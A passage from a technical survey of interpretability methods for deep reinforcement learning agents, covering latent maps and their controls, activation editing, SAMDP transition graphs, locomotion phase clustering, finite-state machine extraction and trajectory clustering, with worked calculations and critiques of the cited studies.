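*Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* (McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues, 2021) gives a more serious reason to doubt that latent maps show what an agent has learned. The researchers trained policies to pick up an object with a simulated robot arm. Some policies received camera images, while others received codes from a variational autoencoder, a separate network that learns to compress each image into a short vector and reconstruct the image from it. The autoencoder had been trained on 10,000 images before the policies began training.

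McInroe and colleagues recorded three successful episodes, passed them through trained and untrained policies of both types, and used PCA to plot the activations of the last shared layer in three dimensions. They coloured the points by reward, which rises as the gripper approaches the object.

| Input to the policy | Trained policy | Untrained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder codes | Organised by reward | Organised by reward to a similar degree |
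| Camera images | Organised by reward | Not organised by reward |

The untrained policy had random weights and had learned nothing about picking up objects, so the organisation of its latent representations must have come from the autoencoder's codes. This organisation persisted under four different ways of drawing the random weights.

A short calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose the weights $w$ of a hidden unit are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $s^2$. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the expected squared difference in the unit's weighted sum is

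$$\mathbb{E}\left[(w\cdot x - w\cdot x')^2\right] = s^2\,\lVert x - x'\rVert^2$$

A random layer with many units roughly preserves the relative distances between its inputs. A ReLU can shrink the difference between two values but can't enlarge it. If the inputs are already organised by reward, the activations probably will be too.

The experiment shows that a map of a trained network is not enough by itself to establish that reinforcement learning organised the map. Anyone who saw only the map of the trained policy with autoencoder codes could easily have drawn that conclusion by mistake.

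The objection doesn't hold for the camera-image policies. The trained network was visibly organised by reward and the untrained one was not, so training made a difference. These policies are the closer comparison for the Atari agents, which also learned from images, but they don't show whether training made a difference there too, because features such as the number of bricks may be much easier to recover from raw pixels than the distance between a gripper and an object.

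The experiment is small, with at most 120 points in each plot because each episode lasts 40 actions. McInroe and colleagues judged the organisation by eye. They also draw a more positive lesson, compatible with the first, that good codes help a policy learn faster. When the object was always in the same place, policies given codes succeeded almost every time by 10,000 episodes, compared with about 20% for policies given images.

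In another of their maps, every activation vector of an image-based policy fell on a single point even as the object's position varied, and the policy never learned the task. This map is hard to misread because PCA chooses the directions with the most variance. If the points coincide in those directions, they coincide in every direction, which means the network had stopped distinguishing between its inputs.

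### Controls for a latent map

The robot-arm experiment suggests a set of comparisons to make before crediting training with the structure in a map.

| Control | Procedure | What it means if the structure is still there |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Give the same observations to the same architecture with random weights | Training need not have created it |
| Random inputs | Give the trained network noise | It comes from the architecture or the mapping method |
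| Raw observations | Map the network's inputs directly | It was already in the observations |
| Other seeds and settings | Repeat the map, and also repeat the training | It does not depend on one lucky run |
| Full-space neighbours | Look for the same pattern without any map | It is not a product of the flattening |

Yasui, Matuki and Sato (2026), in *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies*, show that a map can have structure even when it uses no activations. They ran TD3 agents that control simulated walking robots and used UMAP to map the robots' movement. With body states alone, the HalfCheetah robot's moves between clusters tended to circle the centre of the map in one direction. A score for this tendency, from 0 to 1, averaged 0.61, and it rose to 0.76 when they added actions and the next step's state and action. Running is a repeating cycle, so a ring in a map of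 $h$ would not be enough to show that the network divides a stride into phases.

*S2A2* reports that its t-SNE maps use PCA starting positions, an automatic learning rate and fixed seeds, which lets other researchers reproduce them. Testing whether the same clusters appear with other seeds requires repeating the maps with different seeds. Agents from separate training runs also need separate maps, because the same hidden unit can respond to different things in each agent.

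Comparing maps by eye is unreliable, so it helps to measure the structure. For each state, the analyst can find the $k$ nearest states in the full latent space and calculate the share with the same label, such as "ball above the bricks". The analyst should exclude neighbours from the same episode, because successive frames are nearly identical and would make almost any network look organised.

In an invented example, half the states have the label, so chance agreement is 0.50. Agreement is 0.92 for the trained network, 0.88 for the untrained one and 0.87 for the raw observations. The untrained network already has 0.38 of the trained network's 0.42 advantage over chance, even though the trained network's map would probably look very well organised.

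Luo, Green and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development*, made an early comparison between good and bad policies. They drew t-SNE maps for three policies that steer a simulated drone into cubes and coloured each point by the action taken. The colours mostly formed groups in the good policy's map but were scattered in the map of a policy with very little training. However, the barely trained policy chose each action with about equal probability, so its colours would have been scattered however well organised its latent representations were. Colouring the points by something other than the sampled action, such as the nearest cube's position, would have been a better test.

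Some questions can be answered without a two-dimensional map. In *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Liu and Borisyuk (2024) studied agents that learned to navigate a maze. They froze each agent at 36 points in training, ran every copy from the same starting positions, and measured distances between routes in the full activation space. The agents' activity became consistent with location early in training, before they had fully developed their navigation strategies.

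### Editing activations

Even a map that passes every control can show only that $h$ varies with some feature of the game, not that the feature affects the action. For example, the Seaquest agent's map separated states with a diver on board from states without one, but carrying a diver did not raise the agent's value estimates.

The most direct way to find out whether a difference in activations matters is to change the activations and see what the agent does. In the last hidden layer, the immediate effect is easy to calculate. If $\Delta h$ is the difference between the average representations of two clusters, adding it to $h$ changes the scores by

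$$\Delta z = W\,\Delta h$$

If $\Delta z$ is the same for every action, the difference between the two clusters has no effect on the action probabilities, even if the clusters look far apart. In the toy policy at step 1, changing $h_2$ from 1 to 2.5 raises the logit of stay from 1 to 2.5. The logit of left is 2, so the preferred action changes from left to stay. Measuring the effect on a whole episode, or the effect of edits in earlier layers, requires running the network.

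*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) applied this kind of test to an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

A layer about halfway through the network has 32,768 activations, arranged as 128 grids of 16 by 16. Mini and colleagues looked at the grids and found 11 that seemed to track the cheese, with high activations at its location. At that stage the evidence was correlational, like the evidence from a latent map.

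They then ran the network on one maze but replaced the activations in those 11 grids with activations from another. If the grids carry the cheese's location, the effect should depend on where the cheese was in the other maze. Across 200 mazes, the most probable action at a key junction changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place. The gap is evidence that the cheese's location affects the choice. The 11% suggests that the grids also carry other information. A different cheese location need not change the action, because the agent sometimes ignores the cheese, and two locations can call for the same turn.

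Mini and colleagues also set a single activation in one grid to 5.5. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They had tuned the value by hand on one maze, and an artificial value might push a network into a state it would never reach by itself. This concern applies less to the replacement test, which used activations from real mazes.

The researchers could only partly control the agent. To measure how well they could steer it, they removed the cheese, tried to steer the agent to each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any of the edits, so other parts of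 the network probably also encode the cheese's location.

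## Turning an episode's path into a graph

A latent trajectory is the sequence $h_1, h_2, \dots, h_T$ of an agent's last-hidden-layer vectors from one episode. It preserves the order of these representations, whereas a latent map shows only where they lie. Analysts can measure this path directly or condense it into a graph whose nodes are groups of similar states and whose edges are the agent's moves between those groups.

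### Measuring the path

The step length is the distance that the representation moves in one time step, and the total length is the sum of the steps:

$$d_t = \lVert h_{t+1} - h_t \rVert, \qquad L = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} d_t$$

In the toy episode, the step lengths are 0.22 and 0.36 and the total length is 0.584. The straight-line distance from the first representation to the last is 0.583, so the path is almost straight. An agent that keeps repeating a cycle would have a long path but end up close to where it started.

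A sudden jump is a step much longer than usual, for example more than five times the episode's median step length. Many jumps have ordinary causes, such as a lost life that resets the screen or a missing end-of-episode flag. A jump is more interesting if the observation hardly changed, because the network then reacted strongly to a small difference.

The path returns to an earlier region when two representations are close together but far apart in time:

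$$\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert \le r \quad \text{and} \quad j - i > w$$

The gap $w$ rules out pairs that are close only because little time has passed. The median step length is a reasonable first choice for the radius $r$. Counting returns could have shown, without any map, that the Breakout agent kept returning to states with only a few bricks left. But a return in latent space doesn't prove that the game returned to the same state, since different screens can produce similar representations.

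These lengths are only comparable within one network. If every activation in the last hidden layer doubled and the output weights halved, the agent would behave identically but its path would be twice as long. Length also includes movement that has no effect on the action. To exclude that movement, an analyst can track the difference between the top two logits. In the toy episode, the logit for left minus the logit for stay is 1.0, then 0.5, then −0.3, so the second step moved the agent further towards choosing stay than the first did.

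### Why a line on a map is not the agent's path

Joining the points on a latent map in time order produces a line that can be mistaken for the agent's route. On a PCA map, the segment between two points is at least the projection of a straight line in latent space. t-SNE and UMAP position only the recorded points, so a location halfway between two of them doesn't correspond to a representation halfway between the originals.

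Suppose a robot's representations trace a ring once per stride. t-SNE might cut the ring open and lay it out as an arc. The line for one step in every stride would then cross the whole map, even though that step covers no more distance in latent space than the others. The line might also pass over clusters that the agent never visited during that stride, or cross another line even though the two paths were never close in latent space.

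Even a straight line in latent space includes representations that never occurred, because the agent goes from $h_t$ to $h_{t+1}$ in a single step. *Graying the black box* shows moves between Atari states as arrows on a three-dimensional t-SNE map. The extra dimension should reduce accidental crossings, but arrow lengths are still unreliable. It is safer to calculate jumps and returns from the full vectors and to use the arrows only to see which point came next.

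Labelling each point makes a path easier to describe. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) uses a PCA map to follow a language model's activations through a game. It gives each choice a centre on the map and labels each round with the nearest one. In the example game, the path moved from one choice's centre to another's when the model reasoned at length, but stayed near the first centre when it reasoned little. Even the nearest centre can be far away, so the distance is worth reporting with the label.

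### The SAMDP algorithm

If the groups of states aren't known in advance, a clustering algorithm can find them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models* (Baram, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016) uses this approach to build a semi-aggregated Markov decision process (SAMDP) from a DQN agent's rollouts. The SAMDP replaces single states with clusters of states, and single actions with "skills", which are whatever the agent does between entering one cluster and reaching another, however many steps that takes.

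The algorithm has five stages.

1. Run the agent, with 5% random moves, and record its activations and Q-values in order.
2. Reduce each state's 512 activations to two t-SNE coordinates.
3. Cluster the states by three numbers: the two coordinates and the value estimate.
4. Count the moves between clusters and estimate each skill's average duration and reward.
5. Repeat with different settings, score the resulting graphs and keep the best.

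The clustering method is a version of K-means, which alternates between assigning each point to its nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its points. The ordinary version ignores time. Baram and colleagues changed the assignment so that a point's neighbours along the trajectory also count:

$$c(x_t) = \arg\min_i \sum_{j=t-w}^{t+w} \lVert x_j - \mu_i \rVert^2$$

where $\mu_i$ is the centre of cluster $i$ and $w$ is the number of steps to include on each side. For example, suppose two centres lie at 0 and 10 on a line and three successive points lie at 2, 6 and 2. Ordinary K-means assigns the middle point to the centre at 10. With $w = 1$, the summed squared distances are 44 to the centre at 0 and 144 to the centre at 10, so the middle point stays with its neighbours and the graph avoids two spurious moves.

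A skill must end in a different cluster from the one where it began, so steps within a cluster add to its duration but don't count as moves. The algorithm also ignores very brief visits to a cluster and deletes edges with a probability below 0.1.

The graph has its own value estimates. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from cluster $i$ to cluster $j$, $R_{ij}$ is the average discounted reward on the way and $k_{ij}$ is the average number of steps, then

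$$V_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\left(R_{ij} + \gamma^{k_{ij}} V_j\right)$$

Baram and colleagues write this in matrix form as $(I + \gamma^k P)^{-1} r$, where the plus sign should be a minus.

They tried 15 to 25 clusters and values of $w$ from 1 to 7, and scored each graph in four ways.

| Score | What it measures | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Value error | Distance between the graph's values and the DQN's average estimates | Low |
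| Inertia | Spread of the points around their cluster centres | Low |
| Entropy | Uncertainty about the next cluster, weighted by cluster size | Low |
| Intensity factor | Moves that stay within a cluster, relative to moves into it | High |

No setting is likely to score best on all four measures. On Breakout, a small $w$ produced compact clusters with many moves between them, and a large $w$ produced looser clusters with fewer moves. To choose, Baram and colleagues ranked the graphs by each score and looked for one that came first in all four rankings. If there was none, they looked for one in the top two of every ranking, then the top three, and so on.

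### From labels to a transition table

Suppose clustering gives an episode of 20 steps these labels:

A A A B B C C A A A A B B B B A A B C C

Of the 19 moves from one step to the next, 12 stay in the same cluster. The graph's edges come from the other seven.

| From | To A | To B | To C | Average steps before leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 (1.00) | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 (0.33) | – | 2 (0.67) | 4 before A, 1.5 before C |
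| C | 1 (1.00) | 0 | – | 2 |

The numbers in brackets are probabilities. The final visit to C doesn't count towards the average duration because the episode ended before the agent left. With several episodes, the analyst should count each one separately and add up the tables.

Small choices can change the graph considerably. If the analyst ignored visits of only one step, the last B would disappear, and B would lead to A and C equally often.

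The table also doesn't show that both short visits to B led to C and the long one led to A. The agent's next move might depend on what happened earlier, even though the probabilities of 0.33 and 0.67 make the choice at B look random. Three visits are too few to tell. Baram and colleagues acknowledge that an SAMDP need not be Markovian, which means that the current cluster may not be enough to predict the next one.

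### What the Atari graphs showed

In *Visualizing Dynamics*, Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (2016) drew graphs with 20 clusters for Breakout and Pacman. They placed each node at the average t-SNE position of its cluster and examined each cluster's average screen. One Breakout cluster had a single main exit, and its average screen showed the agent carving a tunnel on the left. Two others had several exits and blurred average screens. In Pacman, clusters corresponded to parts of the maze, such as the north-west.

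Each cluster led to only a few others, which Ben Zrihem and colleagues take as a sign that the clusters are localised in time. But sparse graphs are weak evidence about the network, because successive screens are similar whatever it has learned and the clustering method tends to keep neighbouring steps together. In the larger study, deleting edges below 0.1 also limited each cluster to at most ten exits.

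Baram and colleagues compared their chosen graph with 10,000 graphs built from random clusters. None of the random graphs beat it on any score. But random clusters scatter successive steps across the graph, so almost any clustering that groups similar steps together should beat them. A comparison with clusters of raw screens, or of activations from an untrained network, would have been a harder test.

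The graph's values also correlated strongly with the DQN's estimates, which is encouraging because they come from recorded rewards and moves. However, the comparison is not independent, because the value estimate was one of the three numbers used for clustering and value error was used to help select the graph.

In the most practical experiment, an "eject button", Baram and colleagues built one transition table from the highest-scoring episodes and another from the lowest-scoring ones. They then let the agent play new episodes and stopped any whose path was more likely under the second table.

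| Game | Average score, all episodes | Average score, episodes not stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 293 | 400 |
| Seaquest | 5,641 | 6,780 |
| Pacman | 230 | 241 |

They describe this as a performance gain, but the agent did not play any better. If one episode would score 100 and another 500, stopping the first raises the average from 300 to 500, though the second still scores 500. The results do suggest that the graph can identify episodes that are going badly, at least in Breakout and Seaquest. Showing a gain would require an expert or another policy to take over the stopped episodes and score more than the agent would have. It would also help to know whether the graph gives a better warning than a low value estimate, which is much easier to compute.

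The graph built by Baram and colleagues doesn't show what the agent does within a skill, or whether two skills are the same behaviour in different places. They warn that the skills depend on the clusters, so any artefacts of the clustering method carry over to the skills. They did not test agents trained without value estimates, such as those that learn a policy directly.

### Phases in a running robot

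In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) applied a similar method to HalfCheetah, a simulated runner with one front leg and one back leg. Walking and running have natural phases, such as landing and pushing off, and they wanted to know whether a trained policy's movement also divides into phases.

The data came from five recorded episodes of 1,000 steps, played by a TD3 agent trained to an average return of about 9,668. UMAP mapped each step's state to two dimensions, and Ward clustering then grouped the points. Ward clustering starts with every point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the pair of clusters whose merger adds least to the variance within clusters.

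To choose the number of clusters, Yasui and colleagues calculated how uncertain the next cluster is, given the current one. If $N_i$ steps belong to cluster $i$, $N_{ij}$ of them lead to cluster $j$ and $N$ is the total number of steps, this conditional entropy is

$$H_c = -\sum_i \frac{N_i}{N} \sum_j \frac{N_{ij}}{N_i}\log\frac{N_{ij}}{N_i}$$

They tried every number of clusters from 2 to 20, and $H_c$ was lowest with 10.

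The graph has two main cycles. In the shorter one, the robot is in the air (cluster 0), lands on its front leg, pulls in its back leg, leans back and takes off again (cluster 5), then returns to cluster 0. In the longer one, it goes from cluster 5 through clusters 6, 7, 8 and 9, landing and jumping again before it returns to cluster 0. Of the 546 steps in cluster 5, 276 led to cluster 0 and 244 to cluster 6. Every other cluster led to one particular cluster more than 70% of the time. Yasui and colleagues suggest that the longer cycle occurs when the robot fails to get straight back to cluster 0, which would make it a recovery from an imperfect jump.

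They next fitted a surrogate model to the actions in each phase. It was an additive model, which predicts each motor command as a sum of separate curves, one per feature of the state:

$$a = b + \sum_i f_i(s_i)$$

Plotting each curve shows how a feature such as torso height affects the command. The models' $R^2$, the share of the variation in the commands that they reproduced, ranged from 0.61 in the front-leg landing phase to 0.90 in cluster 5. Yasui and colleagues attribute the low values to abrupt forces at landing. Another possible reason is that an additive model can't represent interactions, such as a leg angle whose effect depends on the robot's speed. A high $R^2$ doesn't show that the surrogate could keep the robot running, because small errors can build up over successive steps.

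Torso height strongly influenced the commands in the airborne phase. To study the branch, Yasui and colleagues fitted separate models to the cluster 5 steps that led to cluster 0 and those that led to cluster 6. The body's tipping speed contributed more to the commands before a move to cluster 6. They interpret this as the policy switching course according to the body's momentum.

That hypothesis is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't test it. The models predict motor commands, not the next cluster, and a feature can appear to contribute more in one group just because it varies more there. A direct test would be to start the simulator in a cluster 5 state, change only the tipping speed and record which cluster follows.

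### What body states reveal about the network

Yasui and colleagues conclude that the policy has internally acquired a phase structure, but they clustered the 17 numbers that describe the robot's posture and velocities, not the activations of the policy's hidden layers. The graph therefore describes the behaviour of the robot and its policy together. A wind-up toy also walks in repeated phases without a network, so such phases alone do not show that the policy represents them internally.

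The policy contributes to the cycle, since random commands would be unlikely to produce a steady run. But the TD3 network, which has no memory, doesn't need to track the phase, because the body's position and speed already indicate where the robot is in its stride. The network can map each state to a command without dividing states into groups.

Clustering $h$ on the same steps would examine the network more directly. That graph would still need the untrained-network control. If the two kinds of take-off were more clearly separated in the trained network than in both the input and the untrained network, that would be evidence that training had shaped the representation to reflect the branch.

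### Does the entropy rule favour lingering?

Unlike the SAMDP graph, $H_c$ includes steps that stay in the same cluster. In a May 2026 follow-up, Yasui and colleagues point out that this could distort the choice, because if the agent lingers in a cluster, the next cluster is usually the same one and is easy to predict.

A perfectly regular gait makes the effect easy to calculate. If the robot spends $n$ steps in each cluster, one step in $n$ leads to the next cluster and the rest stay, so

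$$H_c = -\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{1}{n} - \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\log\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

| Number of clusters | $H_c$, stride of 100 steps | $H_c$, stride of 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0 |

Both gaits are completely regular, yet the rule selects two clusters for the slow stride and ten for the fast one. It favours clusters that last either a single step or very long, and penalises those in between.

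The HalfCheetah result belongs at the fast end. Only 244 of the 4,995 moves in its transition table (4.9%) stay in the same cluster, so the agent rarely lingers. The table's $H_c$ is about 0.42, whereas splitting the shorter cycle, which takes about six steps, into two clusters of three steps each would give 0.64 even if the gait were perfectly regular. Lingering therefore can't explain the choice of ten phases. A different concern is that nearly every "phase" lasts one time step, so the graph is close to a list of the successive frames in a stride.

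Leaving out the steps that stay in a cluster would remove the bias towards lingering. But with only two clusters, the agent could only move from each one to the other, so the entropy would be zero however erratic its behaviour. Baram and colleagues avoided this extreme by considering only graphs with at least 15 clusters.

### A new score on three robots

In the follow-up, Yasui and colleagues replaced $H_c$ with a score that rewards frequent moves to a single main successor:

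$$C_{\text{ext}} = \sum_i w_i\,(1 - P_{ii})\,\max_{j\neq i} P_{ij}$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of steps in cluster $i$, and $P_{ii}$ is the probability of staying in that cluster. The score tends to rise with the number of clusters, so they rescaled both to run from 0 to 1 and chose the number of clusters at which the score was highest relative to that number. They also added each step's action, the next state and the next action to the clustering features.

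They tested the old and new methods on HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Walker2D, with ten random seeds each.

| Robot | Phases, old method | Phases, new method | $C_{\text{ext}}$, old method | $C_{\text{ext}}$, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6.0 | 10.3 | 0.174 | 0.462 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.0 | 7.7 | 0.775 | 0.846 |
| Walker2D | 6.3 | 12.3 | 0.007 | 0.023 |

The old method found an average of eight phases for HalfCheetah, with a standard deviation of 1.8, so the first study's count of ten does not establish a fixed property of the gait. Changing only the selection rule barely raised HalfCheetah's score, from 0.775 to 0.776. This small change fits the low rate of lingering in HalfCheetah's first transition table.

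The new method was designed to raise $C_{\text{ext}}$, so its higher scores are not surprising. A fairer measure is how consistently the moves circle the map in one direction, which rose from 0.37 to 0.67 for Ant and from 0.40 to 0.48 for Walker2D. The Walker2D increase is small compared with the standard deviations, which are above 0.2. Most of the improvement for Ant came from the extra features, which raised the measure to 0.65 without the new rule.

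$C_{\text{ext}}$ is also biased, but against staying in a phase for many steps. In a perfectly regular gait with $n$ steps per phase, the probabilities of leaving a phase and of reaching the next one are both $1/n$, so the score is $1/n^2$. A regular gait with ten-step phases would score only 0.01. Walker2D's score of 0.023 could come from regular phases of six or seven steps or from irregular moves.

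Reporting both the average time spent in a phase and the share of exits that go to its main successor would be clearer. In the first HalfCheetah study, for example, 563 of the 763 moves from cluster 0 went to cluster 1, or 74%. Only 626 of those moves left cluster 0, so cluster 1 received 90% of the exits.

### Finite-state machines from recurrent agents

In a recurrent agent, the path also depends on the memory vector. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) converted such agents into Moore machines. A Moore machine has a finite set of states, each with a fixed action, and a table that gives the next state for each pair of current state and observation symbol.

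The conversion uses autoencoders whose middle layer can take only the values −1, 0 and 1.

1. Run the trained agent and record its memory vectors and the features it extracts from each observation.
2. Train one autoencoder to compress and reconstruct the memory vectors, and another to do the same for the features.
3. Insert both into the network, so that all memory and all observations pass through the discrete codes.
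4. If performance drops, train the new network to match the original's action probabilities.
5. Run it again, treat each distinct code as a state or symbol, and record which codes follow which.
6. Merge states that always lead to the same actions, which gives the smallest equivalent machine.

Rounding makes a finite description possible. A code with 64 three-valued units has about $3 \times 10^{30}$ possible values, but the Pong agent used only around 380 of them, and merging reduced these to three or four.

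These codes become part of a working agent, unlike clusters on a map, so researchers can measure how much the simplification reduces the agent's performance. Koul and colleagues first tested the method on small artificial tasks where they knew the smallest correct machine. The method recovered that machine in 11 of 12 tests. They then applied it to six Atari games, trying four combinations of code sizes for each.

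| Game | Original score | Machine's score | States after merging | What determines the next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 3–4 | The current observation |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | Nothing: the agent always moves up |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 24–33 | Memory |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 13–14 | Both |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 8–11 | Both |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 6–12 | Both |

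The Bowling agent plays a fixed sequence of actions and ignores the screen, which is hard to notice from watching it play. The results for Breakout and Space Invaders need more caution because the machines play much worse than the original agents. After clearing the first Breakout board, the machine doesn't press the fire button and the game times out. The autoencoder reconstructed such rare situations poorly, so the machine can't be used to learn how the original agent handles them.

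Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that merging states can also make a machine harder to understand, because logically equivalent states may correspond to very different moments in the game. They kept the unmerged machine and collapsed long sequences with no branches into single arrows. This left only the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation.

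To find out which decisions mattered, the researchers removed branches one at a time, starting with the least used, and sent the agent down the most common branch instead. They kept each change if the score fell by no more than a set tolerance. In all seven Atari games, they could remove every decision point without lowering the score. One Space Invaders machine had 102 decision points before pruning and none afterwards, and it scored 1,820 both times.

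One Pong machine entered one of three loops at the start of each round, depending on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. Always taking the same loop worked just as well. An attention map, which shows the parts of the screen that affect the network most, would have highlighted the ball, and an analyst might have concluded that the agent was tracking it.

This seems to contradict Koul and colleagues' finding that the Pong agent uses only the current observation. But both descriptions can fit the same play because these versions of the games were deterministic. If a game always unfolds the same way, each screen also indicates how much time has passed, so an agent can choose the same actions from the screen or from a memorised sequence.

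These agents therefore didn't need observations to earn their scores in those games, but the original networks may still have used them, and the agents might not cope if the ball started somewhere else. The results were different in control tasks with an element of chance. The CartPole machines kept two decision points, with clear rules based on the pole's speed and angle, and one Lunar Lander machine kept 184 of its original 195. In stochastic versions of the Atari games, different episodes passed through mostly different states, and the machines were too large to interpret easily.

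Sometimes researchers know in advance which finite-state machine a task requires and can look for it in the agent's memory. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) reports that a linear classifier recovered the task machine's state from memory with more than 99% accuracy for a simulated four-legged robot and 94% in a grid world. The memory belonged to a separate prediction network, not the one that chose the actions. Editing the memory would better test whether the agent uses this information.

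Finite-state machines can also stand in for a network that is too complicated to check. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) trains a recurrent policy with PPO and then builds a finite-state controller that imitates it. Given an exact model of the environment, a verification program can calculate the controller's expected reward instead of estimating it from sample runs. The calculated value applies only to the controller, because the network may act differently in states where the imitation is poor. The calculation is therefore useful if the controller replaces the network.

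## Grouping stretches of path in a Mountain Car policy

SAMDP and phase graphs group single time steps. One step shows where an agent is but not where it is heading, so an analyst may prefer to group short stretches of path. In *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, Remman and Lekkas (2024) grouped stretches of the latent trajectories of an agent that drives a simulated car. They looked for behaviour modes, which are consistent ways of acting in one kind of situation. The task is small enough to check some of their conclusions by calculation.

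### The car and the changed reward

In Mountain Car, a car starts near the bottom of a valley and has to reach the top of the right-hand hill. The state is its position $x$ and velocity $v$, and the action $a$ is a thrust between −1 (full left) and 1 (full right). The documentation page, Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous*, gives the rules of motion:

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.0015\,a_t - 0.0025\cos(3x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + v_{t+1}$$

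The engine can add at most 0.0015 to the velocity in one step, while the slope can take away up to 0.0025. An episode normally begins with the car at rest between −0.6 and −0.4. From there, full thrust to the right can't carry it to the goal at 0.45, so it first has to back up the left hill to gather speed.

The standard reward is 100 at the goal, with a small penalty for thrust at every step. Remman and Lekkas replaced the penalty with −1 per step, so a higher total always means a faster episode. An episode of $n$ steps earns $101 - n$.

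They trained a SAC policy for 100,000 steps, saved a copy every 1,000 steps and kept the best one. They then ran it from 100 starting states on an even grid of positions and velocities, taking the policy's mean action at each step. The grid covers a far wider range than the usual starting states, including states where the car is already moving fast.

### From 64 activations to 13 coordinates

The policy's last hidden layer has 64 units, so each time step gives a vector of 64 activations. Several units were constant or nearly duplicated others. Using PCA, Remman and Lekkas found that 13 components account for about 99.9% of the variance, a threshold they chose by trial and error. They used PCA only to choose the number of dimensions and computed the 13 coordinates with PaCMAP.

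This network has no memory, so $h$ depends only on the task's two state variables, position and velocity, and every recorded vector lies on a two-dimensional sheet inside the 64-dimensional space. The sheet bends, and PCA needs many straight directions to cover it, so the 13 components don't mean that the policy represents 13 separate quantities.

The choice of PaCMAP's neighbour setting is more of a concern. Remman and Lekkas tried many settings and chose the one whose two-dimensional map separated the data most clearly while keeping the trajectories structured. Selecting for clear separation makes distinct clusters more likely, whatever the policy has learned.

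### Cutting a path at characteristic points

They clustered the paths with TRACLUS, which Lee, Han and Whang (2007) developed in *Trajectory Clustering* for data such as hurricane tracks and the movements of elk and deer. TRACLUS cuts every path into straight segments and clusters the segments from all the paths together. This lets it find stretches that comparing whole paths could miss, such as when two hurricanes follow the same course for a day and then separate.

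The cuts fall at characteristic points, where a path changes course sharply. To find them, the algorithm compares the number of bits needed to describe a stretch of path in two ways. Keeping the original steps takes the sum of $\log_2$ of their lengths. Replacing them with one straight segment takes $\log_2$ of its length, plus $\log_2$ of the perpendicular distance and $\log_2$ of the angle distance between the segment and each step it replaces. The algorithm lengthens the segment one point at a time until replacing takes more bits than keeping, then cuts at the previous point.

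These invented paths have two steps each:

| Path | Cost of keeping both steps | Cost of one segment | Cut in the middle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (8, 1), (16, 0) | 6.0 | 4.0 | No |
| (0, 0), (8, 8), (16, 0) | 7.0 | 16.0 | Yes |
| (0, 0), (16, 2), (32, 0) | 8.0 | 9.0 | Yes |

The bottom path is the top one at twice the size, but only the larger one is cut, so the cuts depend on the units of measurement. An analyst can choose sensible units for hurricane paths, but PaCMAP's coordinates have no natural unit.

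The scan is also an approximation. Lee and colleagues found that about 80% of its choices matched those of an exact search, which would take far too long on most data.

### Distances between segments

TRACLUS measures how far apart two segments are by adding three distances, with equal weights by default:

$$d_\perp = \frac{l_{\perp 1}^2 + l_{\perp 2}^2}{l_{\perp 1} + l_{\perp 2}}, \qquad d_\parallel = \min(l_{\parallel 1}, l_{\parallel 2}), \qquad d_\theta = \lVert L \rVert \sin\theta$$

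Here $l_{\perp 1}$ and $l_{\perp 2}$ are the distances from the ends of the shorter segment to the line through the longer one. Projecting those ends perpendicularly onto that line gives two points, and $l_{\parallel 1}$ and $l_{\parallel 2}$ are the distances from each point to the nearer end of the longer segment. $\lVert L \rVert$ is the length of the shorter segment, and $\theta$ is the angle between the two segments. If the angle is 90° or more, $d_\theta$ equals $\lVert L \rVert$.

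For example, suppose a long segment runs from (0, 0) to (10, 0) and a short one from (2, 1) to (6, 4). The perpendicular distance is (1 + 16)/5 = 3.4, the parallel distance is 2 and the angle distance is 5 × 0.6 = 3, for a total of 8.4. If the agent travelled along the short segment in the opposite direction, the angle distance would be 5 and the total 10.4. Two stretches through the same region can therefore count as different when the agent travels through it in different directions.

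Very short segments weaken this distinction. Their angle distance to any other segment is small, so a short segment can link two segments that point in different directions into one cluster. Lee and colleagues found that making the segments 20–30% longer generally improved the clusters.

### Core segments, noise and the entropy rule

Two segments are neighbours if the distance between them is at most $\epsilon$. A core segment has at least *MinLns* neighbours, counting itself. A border segment has fewer but is a neighbour of a core segment, and every other segment is noise. A cluster consists of core segments joined through their neighbours and the border segments that neighbour them. TRACLUS also discards a cluster if its segments come from too few paths.

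To choose $\epsilon$, Lee and colleagues look for the value that minimises the entropy, in bits, of the segments' shares of all neighbours. If $n_i$ is the number of neighbours of segment $i$, its share is

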